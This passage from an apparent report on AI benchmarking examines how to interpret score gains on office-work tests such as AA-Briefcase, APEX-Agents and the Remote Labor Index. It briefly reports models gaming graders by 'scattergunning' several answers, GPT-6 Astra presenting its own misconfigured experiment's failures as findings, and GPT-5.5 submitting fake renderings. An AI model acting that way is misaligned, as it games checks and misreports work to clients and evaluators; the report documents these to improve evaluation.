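| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1,569 |

Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 4.9 points on the rubric but trails it by 15 Elo points. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 passed almost the same share of criteria, yet they are 131 Elo points apart. Gemini 4 Carbon passed a slightly larger share than either model, but its Elo rating is much lower than theirs.

The Elo rating also includes analytical quality and presentation, which probably explain most of these differences. Anthropic's page doesn't list separate scores for them, but in September Fable 5.1 was 45 points ahead of Opus 5 on analytical quality and 77 points behind on presentation. If the newer models have kept these strengths, Opus 5.5 may lead Fable 5.2 because its documents look better.

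Anthropic's advice fits this pattern, recommending Opus 5.5 for most everyday knowledge work and Fable 5.2 for difficult technical work, including finance. Neither lead is certain. The 15-point Elo gap is only slightly larger than either model's published margin of about 11 points, so it could fairly be called a tie. The evidence for the 4.9-point rubric gap is somewhat stronger, since that gap is up to 2.2 standard errors if luck contributes 15 points to the spread.

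How large a gain looks also depends on the measure used to report it. Fable 5.2's improvement over Fable 5.1 can be reported as 4.6 percentage points on the rubric, 12% fewer failed criteria, or 116 Elo points. All three figures come from the same two rows of the table, but the Elo figure sounds the most impressive. Gains also vary between tests. On AutomationBench, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, so a launch page that featured only that result would make the improvement look much larger.

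Ranking models by reliability can also change which one comes first. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, report that Fable 5.1 had the highest pass rate on a single attempt, at 68.6%, while GPT-6 Astra passed the largest share of tasks on all four attempts, at 56.3%. A firm that runs the same kind of task every week without much checking might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

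### When the test changes too: APEX-Agents

The top score on APEX-Agents rose from 24.0% in January 2026 to 75.5% in September. That would be an extraordinary rise on an unchanged test, but Mercor had revised almost every part of it:

| | Version 1 (January) | Version 1.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 480 | 240 |
| Simulated offices | 33 | 31 |
| Average criteria per task | 4.06 | 3.98 |
| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
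| Several answers where only one is right | Could earn the point | Earn zero |
| Top score at release | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 68.6% (Fable 5.1) |

The main reason for the revision was a behavior that Mercor discovered in July and calls *scattergunning*, in which a model gives several answers to a question that has only one. For example, a banker's agent might report one valuation based on the median of comparable companies and another based on the mean. The old criteria checked only whether the correct figure appeared, so a model could improve its chance of passing by giving more answers. Mercor removed or withheld the scores of models that did this, which left gaps in the summer leaderboard.

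Some of the changes made the test easier. Experts audited the tasks three times and added missing information to the emails and spreadsheets, such as whether a company normally uses the median. The instructions now tell agents that such details are in the files. Mercor also installed the software packages that agents had often tried to use.

Other changes made the benchmark harder. Agents no longer get credit for scattergunning, and the new judge more often fails criteria that a model has met. Its rate of such errors was 8.0% on a hand-graded sample, compared with 5.3% for a judge without the new instructions. If these errors were spread evenly, even a perfect model would pass only about 72% of tasks with four criteria. But Mercor's newsletter lists a score of 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon, so the errors must be spread unevenly. They are probably concentrated in answers that look like hedging.

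The scattergunning rule also widened the gap between generations. It lowered some older models' single-attempt scores by more than 20% but didn't affect most newer models. This is fair if clients dislike hedged answers, but it means part of the measured progress comes from penalizing a behavior that the old test rewarded.

Running one model on both versions is the cleanest way to separate model progress from the effect of revising the test. For example, if Gemini 3 Flash scored 40% on version 1.1, then 16 points of the 51.5-point rise would come from the revision and 35.5 from better models. Bennett and colleagues don't give this breakdown, but other results allow a rough guess.

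Before the revision, Mercor reported about 43% for Fable 5, so scores had already risen by 19 points on something close to the original test. Fable 5.1 then scored 68.6% on the new version, an apparent gain of 25 points in one generation. It gained far less on Mercor's other agent tests, rising from 56.4% to 61.0% in accounting and from 58.8% to 63.6% in software engineering. If the true gain on APEX-Agents was also about five points, the revision added around 20, and roughly 30 points of the rise to 75.5% would reflect better models. This estimate is loose because a model can improve more at banking and law than at accounting, and the scores for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 may come from different settings.

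Artificial Analysis' version still uses most of the original tasks, and its top score of 59.1% also suggests large real gains, though newer models may have trained on those tasks.

Model generations are easier to compare within version 1.1. Opus 5 scored 65.8% and Opus 5.5 scored 73.5%, each with a margin of about five points. The 7.7-point gain is 2.1 standard errors if the scores are treated as unpaired, and a paired test would probably be more decisive. Outsiders can run the paired test because Mercor has released the tasks and its agent. They need to use the same version of the agent, since Mercor warns that results from different versions may not be comparable.

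The two models' scores also need to use the same measure. In January, Gemini 3 Flash passed 24.0% of tasks in full but met 39.5% of criteria on average, so mixing the two measures could show a 15.5-point gain for an unchanged model. Mercor's introduction to the benchmark calls the average the primary measure for ranking models, while the September announcement ranks them by full passes.

### Putting many generations on one scale

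Direct comparisons work for two or three releases, but there are rarely results from the same useful test for models released several years apart, because a test that is hard enough for the newer model is too hard for the older one. Researchers have tried several methods of comparing such models.

GDPval compares every model's work with the same professionals' deliverables, so results from different years share a reference point. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the performance of OpenAI's leading models rose roughly linearly over time. The top score then rose further, to 74% by February 2026. Comparing results across years assumes that graders keep the same standards, but experts who see AI work every day may become harder to impress.

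Equal gains in win rate can also represent different gains in strength. On the Elo scale, going from 50% to 60% adds 70 points, while going from 85% to 95% adds 210. The win rate must flatten as it approaches 100%, even if models keep improving at the same pace. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human baseline with stronger models when this happens. The scale would then lose its direct link to human work, as GDPval-AA's did.

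METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead uses the time a task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues collected human completion times, mostly for software tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's success rate. It can be written as:

*P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (human time ÷ time horizon)^slope)*

The *time horizon* is the length of task on which the model succeeds half the time. With a slope of 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Current models have far longer horizons than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

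Human time is an easy unit to understand, but it is only a loose guide to how difficult office work is for a model. The method also needs tasks long enough that the newest models fail some of them. If a model passes nearly all of them, the horizon is an extrapolation. Without published human completion times, AA-Briefcase can't be placed on this scale.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests instead of relying on one. Ho and colleagues set out the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It borrows *item response theory* from educational testing, which estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the tests are at the same time:

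*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))*

If an old model took tests A and B and a new one took B and C, software can use test B to link them and estimate both models' capabilities on one scale. One index that works this way draws on 37 benchmarks, according to *llm benchmarks*, a personal site that tracks AI scores. The models on the site have results for between 4 and 21 of those benchmarks, with a median of 8. The index's scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a 20-point gain equals the gap between these two models, which came out about 14 months apart.

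This method could handle a revision like the one to APEX-Agents by treating the two versions as separate tests with different difficulties, as long as enough models had been run on both or were linked through other tests. Its main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability. If Fable 5.2 is better at meeting requirements and Opus 5.5 is better at presentation, their order on a single scale depends on which benchmarks are included. The index is therefore better suited to tracking progress over years than to choosing between two recent releases.

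ByteDance Seed (2026), in *EdgeBench*, measured how quickly agents improve their work during a task. The benchmark has 134 tasks, including 19 in professional knowledge work, and each agent works for at least 12 hours. It can submit drafts and receive feedback from a hidden judge, somewhat like a consultant going through several rounds with a client. The researchers ran five models three times per task and fitted each model's average score with this curve:

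*score after time t = maximum score ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ t)^steepness)*

The midpoint is the time an agent takes to reach half of its maximum score. Suppose the maximum is 60 points, the steepness is 1 and the midpoint is four hours. The agent then has 30 points after four hours and 45 after twelve. A newer model with a midpoint of two hours would have about 51 points after twelve. Doubling the speed can therefore raise the final score by a fairly small amount.

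*EdgeBench*'s main result is that learning speed has doubled about every three months among leading models released since September 2025. The paper appeared in July 2026, so the trend covers about ten months, or three doublings, which is too short to project far ahead. GPT models ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code, so some of the differences between models may come from the harnesses.

The paper reports that its curve fits the averaged results with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is weaker support for the three-month trend than it appears. The score is the best so far, so it never falls, and averaging over 134 tasks makes the line smooth. Three other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points out of 100, compared with 0.39 for the chosen one. Even a straight line on a logarithmic time scale was off by only 0.72 points. The fit describes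 how each model improves over a day of work, while the claim about generations depends on comparing a few models released over less than a year.

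## Comparing scores with performance at real jobs

A higher score on a private test matters to a customer only if the newer model produces more usable work. Two evaluations come closer to measuring this than AA-Briefcase does. Epoch AI gives models its own staff's tasks and judges the results by the standard it sets for employees. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that clients paid for and counts how many of a model's attempts a client would accept.

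### One researcher's attempt to automate his job

Epoch's first attempt was small. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks from his own work and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI agents to do each one. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes what happened:

| Task | Result | When Ho expected an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface of an economic model with over forty parameters | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
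| Write a newsletter article from survey data | A readable article with so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | The main text reached Substack, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

For the article, Ho treated the agent as he would a colleague, giving Claude Opus 4.5 two rounds of feedback with about forty comments in total. It added the graphs and links missing from its first draft but introduced new problems, such as text in the wrong part of a graph. Feedback wasn't enough in this case, though most benchmarks don't let agents ask questions or get feedback, which may make agents look worse than they are.

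The exercise is limited as a measurement. One person judged three tasks that he had chosen partly because they would be hard for AI, and he could have worked harder to get good results. But he judged the output by whether he would use it himself, which few benchmarks measure.

### The Epoch Automation Reports

Epoch later turned this idea into a more systematic evaluation, the Epoch Automation Reports. The first, in October 2026, gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list as:

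- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centers
- research design, such as planning an experiment

Each model received roughly the context a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded the models' work against the criteria it would apply to an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 met a similar share of the criteria on AA-Briefcase (61.5%), but that test has no human baseline.

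Hong and colleagues argue that a score of 65% doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria and missed the ones that matter most. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A report like this could satisfy criteria about structure, clarity and data collection even though its main conclusion was wrong.

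The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style, but it produced a graph with too much information, while Epoch's designer had made a simple one. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

The 65% average excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If the 11 remaining tasks have equal weight, adding this one with a perfect score would raise the average to about 68%. The effect is small so far, but it would grow if Epoch kept removing tasks that models can do. The average could then stay around 65% for years while AI took over more of the work, so the list of removed tasks would be at least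 as informative as the score.

In November, Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard, though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, eight points above Fable 5.1's score in October. Eight points is 40% of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on that index.

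A large gain in general capability was therefore not enough to make the model an acceptable substitute for Epoch's staff. Fable 5.2 may still have been more useful than Fable 5.1, since a model that met 90% of the criteria would fall short of the standard but its work would take much less time to fix.

The reports' eleven tasks, with one attempt each, are too few to distinguish models with similar scores. If a model's scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, its average would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. Epoch is also an unusual employer. As a research group that studies AI, it may have a higher standard for a publishable graph than a typical office does.

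### The Remote Labor Index

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the website Upwork and cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis. The projects have a median length of 11.5 hours and a total value of more than $144,000, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. That averages about $600 per project.

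Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. Human evaluators compare the agent's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the *automation rate*, is the share of projects that pass. Brand and Burnham note that three evaluators originally judged each deliverable, and that little is known about how the evaluators were led to think like a paying client.

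The index includes only projects whose results evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so it contains many 3D models, animations and designs, and relatively few documents like those in AA-Briefcase.

The best score has risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year:

| Date | System | Automation rate | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | The company's own agent product |
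| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | Anthropic's Claude Cowork product |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | New harness, up to $50 per project |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | New harness, up to $50 per project |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | New harness, up to $150 per project |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Highest available effort |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Highest available effort |
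| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Highest available effort |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | High effort |

The 2.5% figure is from *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025). The scores for Opus 4.6 and the July models are from 新智元, and the last four are from Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2.

Some of this rise came from better test conditions. In the first round, the standard harnesses gave models one hour and little of the software they needed. Popular programs such as Photoshop didn't run in the Linux environment, so agents had to use weaker alternatives. Agents in one harness made their videos with Google's Veo 3, so their scores partly reflected Veo's weaknesses. Brand and Burnham suspect the early results understated what the models could do.

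By July, agents had 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor and a second agent that acted as a demanding client. The second agent opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety believes this helped turn extra spending into better work. Fable 5 had three times the budget of the other two models, so part of its lead may have come from extra rounds of revision. But the larger budget was meant to offset Fable 5's higher prices, so its advantage was smaller than the threefold difference suggests.

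US export controls interrupted Fable 5's evaluation after 218 projects, of which it had passed about 35. Even if it had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of the others.

### Why Fable 5.2 gained 23 points on one test and 5 on another

Two similar Elo gains on AA-Briefcase accompanied very different gains in acceptable freelance work on the Remote Labor Index. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.1 gained 122 Elo points over Fable 5. Fable 5.2 gained about as much over Fable 5.1 and passed 4.6 percentage points more of the rubric criteria. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.1 scored only 1.8 points higher than Fable 5, rising from 16.1% to 17.9%, while Fable 5.2 scored 23.4 points higher than Fable 5.1. The conditions behind the 16.1% and 17.9% scores may have differed, since one comes from the July evaluation and the other from Anthropic's page.

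The large gain is unlikely to be luck. The two scores correspond to 43 and 99 accepted projects out of 240, and the difference is almost six standard errors even without pairing the results.

**Effort settings.** Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at high effort and the other models at their highest available setting. More effort usually raises scores, so this mismatch probably understates Fable 5.2's gain. It could instead favor Fable 5.2 if each run had a fixed budget, because a model that uses fewer tokens on each draft can make more revisions. Fable 5.2 also costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1, so the same budget buys 25% more tokens. Running both models at both settings with the same token limit would show how the mismatch affects the gain.

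**The all-or-nothing threshold.** The rubric gives partial credit, while a client either accepts a project or doesn't. Suppose any serious fault leads to rejection, and faults occur independently at the same average rate in every project. Then:

*share of projects accepted = e^(−average number of serious faults per project)*

Under this assumption, Fable 5.1's automation rate of 17.9% corresponds to 1.72 serious faults per project, and Fable 5.2's 41.3% to 0.88, about half as many. On AA-Briefcase, the number of failed criteria fell by only 12%. A 12% reduction in serious faults would have raised the automation rate from 17.9% to about 22%, so in this simple model the threshold explains only about 4 points of the 23-point increase.

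It could explain more if many of Fable 5.1's projects fell just short of the acceptable standard, because a small improvement would then bring many of them up to it. Evaluators could test this by recording how much work each rejected project still needed. Artificial Analysis could also use its existing grades to make the comparison in the other direction, by publishing the share of AA-Briefcase tasks on which each model met every criterion.

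**Task types.** Fable 5.2 may have improved much more at visual work than at writing and analysis. Anthropic describes it as the company's best model for 3D design, hardware and motion, and its score on a test of reading charts rose from 44.8% to 73.4%. But GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% on the same test and only 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, so reading charts well is not enough to do well on the Index. If a breakdown by field showed that the gain was concentrated in 3D modeling and animation, with little change in data analysis, task type would be the best explanation. Each field has only about ten projects, so the evaluators would have to combine fields into broader groups.

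Anthropic's table doesn't state the budget per project, the harness or who judged the results, and refers readers to the model's system card for its methods. If Fable 5.2 ran with a better critic than Fable 5.1 did, some of the gain came from the harness, not the model. Rerunning both models in the same harness, with evaluators who don't know which model did the work, would show how much the harness contributed.

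Task type and the threshold together are a more plausible explanation than either alone, but a precise split between them would be hard to defend from these figures.

### Why a good score can overstate workplace value

Benchmark requests usually contain the question that needs answering, but real clients often don't know what to ask. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but didn't mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past August 2027. The answer would have earned full marks under a rubric that covered only her question.

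Brand and Burnham note that benchmark tasks also leave out a company's general policies, processes and strategy, and that removing private information tends to simplify the data. But agents have no colleagues to ask, which may make them look worse than they would in an office.

Preferring tasks that can be graded and training models on tasks similar to those in the test can also raise scores faster than usefulness. Epoch AI compares the first problem to searching under a streetlight, and Hong and colleagues compare the second to teaching a student to the SAT.

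Even a real improvement may save less time than expected, because somebody has to check the work. If rejected work is worthless and accepted projects are as long as the rest, the average saving is:

*hours saved per project = acceptance rate × hours of human work − hours of checking*

The projects in the Remote Labor Index took freelancers 28.9 hours on average. If checking each one took three hours, using Fable 5.1 would save about 2.2 hours per project and using Fable 5.2 about 8.9. The saving would quadruple from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, although the acceptance rate only slightly more than doubled. If checking took six hours, using Fable 5.1 would lose time, while using Fable 5.2 would still save almost six hours per project.

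The formula assumes that the person checking can recognize bad work. 新智元 reports that in one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings, which evaluators could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. A client who looked only at the pictures might have accepted them.

The cost of running the agent also matters. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project in July, each accepted project would have cost about $930, while clients paid an average of $600 per project. At Fable 5.2's acceptance rate, the same spending would come to about $360 per accepted project. These estimates are rough because actual spending may have been well below the limit and the accepted projects may have been cheaper than average.

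A job includes more than the tasks in a benchmark. When AI takes over one task, people move on to the work it still can't do. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, whose hosts prepare questions in advance. If Claude wrote better questions, the difficult part would become understanding the answers and asking good follow-ups during the recording.

### Evidence that scores do track usefulness

Brand and Burnham list many of these problems but still expect progress on work benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, mainly when AI assists with separate tasks. They compare the likely effect to that of coding agents, which have led programmers to spend less time writing code and more time delegating and checking.

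If they are right, models that do well on a private test should also do well on tests closer to real work. The available results support this only in part:

| Model | AA-Briefcase rubric | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's tasks, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 41.3% | Not yet released |
| Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 21.3% | No score reported here |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 20.8% | 65% |

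Fable 5.2 is first on both of the tests it took, and Fable 5 led both AA-Briefcase and the Remote Labor Index in the summer. But Fable 5.1, which leads GPT-6 Astra by 9.5 points on AA-Briefcase, has no lead on the other two tests. GPT-6 Astra is slightly ahead on the Remote Labor Index, by about seven projects out of 240, which could easily be chance. Results from so few models suggest that a clear leader on AA-Briefcase is probably strong at other work too, but that the order of the models below it is weak evidence of how they compare on other work.

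The Center for AI Safety's test of AI judges also supports trusting rankings more than absolute scores. The center calibrated automated judges on older models and used them to grade newer ones. The judges put the models in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about 2.5 times. That would turn true rates of 6.3% and 8.3% into roughly 19% and 21%. Opus 4.8's rate would still be higher than GPT-5.5's, but by about a tenth instead of about a third. AA-Briefcase uses different judges and tasks, so its errors may be smaller, but this result is a good reason to trust its ranking of models more than the size of the gaps between them.

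User reports are less systematic but cover a wider range of work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. This fits the scores well, since the two models are only 15 Elo points apart on AA-Briefcase, while Fable 5.2 scores almost twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the longer projects of the Remote Labor Index. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks Fable 5.2 is often as good as an expert but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He adds that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

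Epoch's chart-making task is the most direct evidence, because the organization changed how it works. It also suggests why benchmark gains and workplace gains can arrive at different times. Models can improve for several generations while people still make the charts, until one more improvement makes the models' work good enough to use. A 4.6-point gain could therefore make no difference to one task but allow a company to delegate another.

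A randomized trial within a company would measure this much better. The company could give some employees the older model and others the newer one, without telling them which, and record the hours they spent on each project, including checking and corrections. The people who normally approve the work would decide whether to accept it. The trial would take weeks and need many projects to detect a small gain, but it would measure hours and accepted work instead of Elo points.

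A smaller company could adapt Ho's method. It could give both models ten projects that its staff have already finished, mix the results with the staff's own versions, and have the usual reviewer accept or reject each one without knowing who made it. With only ten projects, the company could detect only a large difference in acceptance rates. The reviewer's notes on how long each version took to check and fix would probably be more useful than the number of acceptances.

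## Checking a gain reported by a third party

Few companies will run their own trial before choosing a model. Most will look up two scores on a comparison site or in a news article, whose publishers usually didn't run the test. In November 2026, for example, the comparison site BenchLM listed Claude Opus 5 at 1,720 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, and Claude Fable 5.1 at 1,669. By those figures, Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newer model, was 51 points worse than Opus 5, though its standard token prices are twice as high. Artificial Analysis, which owns and runs the test, ranks Fable 5.1 above Opus 5.

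### Tracing a score to its source

A reader who meets a claimed gain can check much of it in a few minutes:

1. Find out who ran the test. A site that lists a score often copied it. With a private test, the number must go back to the owner or to someone the owner gave access.
2. Open the evaluator's own page and look for both models there.
3. Note the benchmark version and the date of each score. If they differ, look for a page that has both models on the same version and date.
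4. Compare the labels: the exact model name, the effort setting and whether a fallback model could step in.
5. Make sure both numbers are the same measure. An Elo rating, a share of criteria passed and a share of tasks passed in full can all appear under one benchmark's name.
6. Subtract the scores and compare the gap with the margins of error.
7. If the gap is small, look for the raw results behind the rating, such as the rubric pass rate, and see whether they favor the same model.

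### Where BenchLM's 1,720 came from

BenchLM says it copied 18 of its 23 rows from another page, which doesn't record who ran the tests. It also labels the AA-Briefcase tasks a public set, although Artificial Analysis has kept all 91 private. This error suggests that nobody checked the listing against Artificial Analysis's own description of the test, though it doesn't prove that any score is wrong.

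In early December, the live Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed Fable 5.1 at 1,669 and Opus 5 at 1,653. BenchLM's figure for Fable 5.1 was therefore current, but its figure of 1,720 for Opus 5 was out of date. That figure matches the rating Artificial Analysis published on 24 July, before Fable 5.1 existed. Most likely, BenchLM or the page it copied saved Opus 5's launch rating and never updated it. Artificial Analysis had since changed its judges and fitting method and added new models to the pool.

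| Source | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 | Model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, 24 July | 1,720 | Not released | |
| Artificial Analysis, 1 September | 1,685 | 1,694 | Fable 5.1, by 9 |
| BenchLM, November | 1,720 | 1,669 | Opus 5, by 51 |
| Artificial Analysis, early December (v1.1) | 1,653 | 1,669 | Fable 5.1, by 16 |

The error is easy to miss because 1,720 is a real rating from the right evaluator. On the current leaderboard, that rating would put Opus 5 eighth instead of fifteenth.

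Correcting the order doesn't make Fable 5.1 clearly better. Under the standard Elo formula, a 51-point lead means that Opus 5 would win 57% of comparisons, while a 16-point lead means that Fable 5.1 would win 52%. Each rating has a published margin of about 8 points. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is about 11 points, so a 16-point lead is only just outside it. That margin probably leaves out the random variation that comes from running each task only once. The fairest description is that the two models are close to tied, and Artificial Analysis used similar words for the 9-point gap in September.

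The rubric results provide a second check on the gain. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5 passed 58% of rubric criteria at max effort. Anthropic later reported 61.5% for Fable 5.1. Pass rates from different dates are safer to compare than Elo ratings because they don't depend on the pool of models or the method of fitting ratings, and Artificial Analysis had kept the same rubric judges. The 3.5-point difference is also consistent with the September finding that Fable 5.1 led on the rubric and trailed on presentation, but it is too small to confirm the gain with only one run per task.

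Scores can be copied without errors like BenchLM's. Raschka copies Intelligence Index scores into a gallery of 110 models, and his software checks the exact model identifier and the index version before it changes anything. If a page fails to load, the whole update stops, so an old score can't end up in a new snapshot. When version 5.0 of the index came out, he kept the earlier scores in separate fields and entered "N/A" for any model without a new one. As a result, only 15 of the 110 models had a version 5.0 total on 2 November. A comparison site that followed the same rules would have many blank cells, which may be why some sites fill them in.

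### How scores lose their context

Artificial Analysis updates its leaderboard in place, so the July rating is available only in its July article and in other people's copies. Fable 5 has already dropped out of the top 15, and Opus 5 is now fifteenth, so one more strong release will push it out too. The leaderboard's own table may then list neither model for anyone who wants to compare them.

News articles can preserve old ratings. The Decoder's article still lists the July ratings of several rival models together, including 1,505 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,254 for GLM-5.2. The outlet also named the evaluator, gave the effort settings and mentioned that Artificial Analysis had worked with Anthropic before the release, but it omitted that Opus 4.8 could replace Opus 5 during the Intelligence Index tests.

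A developer's page has a different weakness, because the developer chooses the competitors. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 compares it with two models from other companies, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, and Fable 5.2 leads the better of the two on AA-Briefcase by 174 points. On the live leaderboard, Meta's Muse Wonder Full, released in October, is only 52 points behind Fable 5.2. Anthropic's table omits both Muse Wonder Full and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which tops the leaderboard. The omissions may be innocent, since the table uses the same columns for 14 tests and Artificial Analysis may not have rated Muse Wonder Full when Anthropic prepared the page. But a reader who takes the list of competitors from a launch page will overestimate the lead.

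Footnotes often get lost when someone copies a table. In the Fable 5.2 column, Anthropic lists a score of 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. Anthropic explains in small print under the number that the score belongs to Mythos 5.2, the version for approved users, and in a footnote that each developer's scores come from different tasks. A site that copied only the numbers would credit Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2's result and rank it against OpenAI's 61% as if both companies' models had taken the same test.

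Outsiders could check a reported gain on most public benchmarks by running both models, but on AA-Briefcase they can run only the public sample project. Running it with the same harness and the published prompts would show whether the software works as described and what the models' documents look like, though it can't confirm a rating of 1,669.

### Independence and access before release

Readers can trace a score back to Artificial Analysis to confirm what the company published. Whether they should believe the score depends on how the company works with the developers it ranks. In July, it disclosed that it had "supported Anthropic to evaluate" Opus 5 before its release, and in September disclosed the same kind of support for Fable 5.1.

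A good argument for early access is that, without it, the only scores on launch day would be the developer's own. The founders, Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, explained why they distrust those scores in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Artificial Analysis* (2026). They recalled that Google had constructed 32 worked examples per topic for Gemini 1.0 Ultra to report a higher MMLU score than GPT-4's. An outside evaluator that tests every model the same way removes this kind of advantage.

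The founders of Artificial Analysis describe two groups of customers. Large companies buy reports and advice, and AI companies buy private tests of what they have built. Cameron describes the private work as very different from the public benchmarking, where developers can't pay for a place. This separation is sensible, but Artificial Analysis can still publicly rank models from a developer that pays it for private tests. Its *FAQ* invites requests for custom benchmarking but doesn't give prices or name clients, so readers can't tell which developers on the leaderboard are customers.

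The interview is less clear about whether developers subsidize the tests. The host, Shawn Wang, suggests that labs give no discounts, and the reply is "there is a mix". But the transcript attributes both remarks to Wang, and the conversation then turns to special access, so the exchange is weak evidence. Wang is also not neutral, since Artificial Analysis names him among its eight backers.

Some of the other backers have ties to companies on the leaderboard. Adam D'Angelo has served on OpenAI's board, and Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross went to work for Meta in 2025. "Independent" is therefore a more accurate description of the company's policy on results than of its financial ties. The ties aren't evidence that these backers influence scores, and publishing their names is better than hiding them.

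With early access, a developer could also provide one model for testing and sell another. To guard against this, Artificial Analysis has a "mystery shopper" policy of testing the public version of the model through accounts that labs can't link to the company. Hill-Smith says that he tells every lab about the policy and that none has objected, since each wants to be sure its competitors can't cheat.

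This is a good safeguard against a large substitution but a weaker one against a small substitution, at least on AA-Briefcase, where luck alone could easily change the rubric pass rate by two points between runs. A full run of an expensive model also costs roughly $2,000. The launch article and the methodology don't mention whether the company has done such a check on this benchmark.

Publication is the least documented part. In its July and September articles, Artificial Analysis doesn't state whether Anthropic saw the scores in advance, whether Anthropic could have blocked bad ones, or how many versions of each model it submitted. A right to withhold results would matter even if every published score were accurate, because readers would see only the launches that went well. There is no sign of such a right, and Artificial Analysis reported in July that Opus 5's hallucination rate had risen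 by 14 points to 50%, which Anthropic would presumably have preferred to leave out.

The dispute over private testing on Arena shows why evaluators should publish these terms before anyone asks. According to a passage Willison quotes, the critics learned of the practice only in discussions with the organizers. Chatbot Arena's *Our response* then stated the policy plainly, so even people who object to it know what it is. A similar paragraph about AA-Briefcase would answer most of the questions above.

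Two proposals would go further by changing who pays or who runs the tests:

- Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. An evaluator would then depend less on any single developer, though it would still depend on the industry.
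- *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside organizations run all the benchmarks in a model's release announcement, with no company seats on their boards and no dominant funder. Developers could also submit their internal tests, which would remain private.

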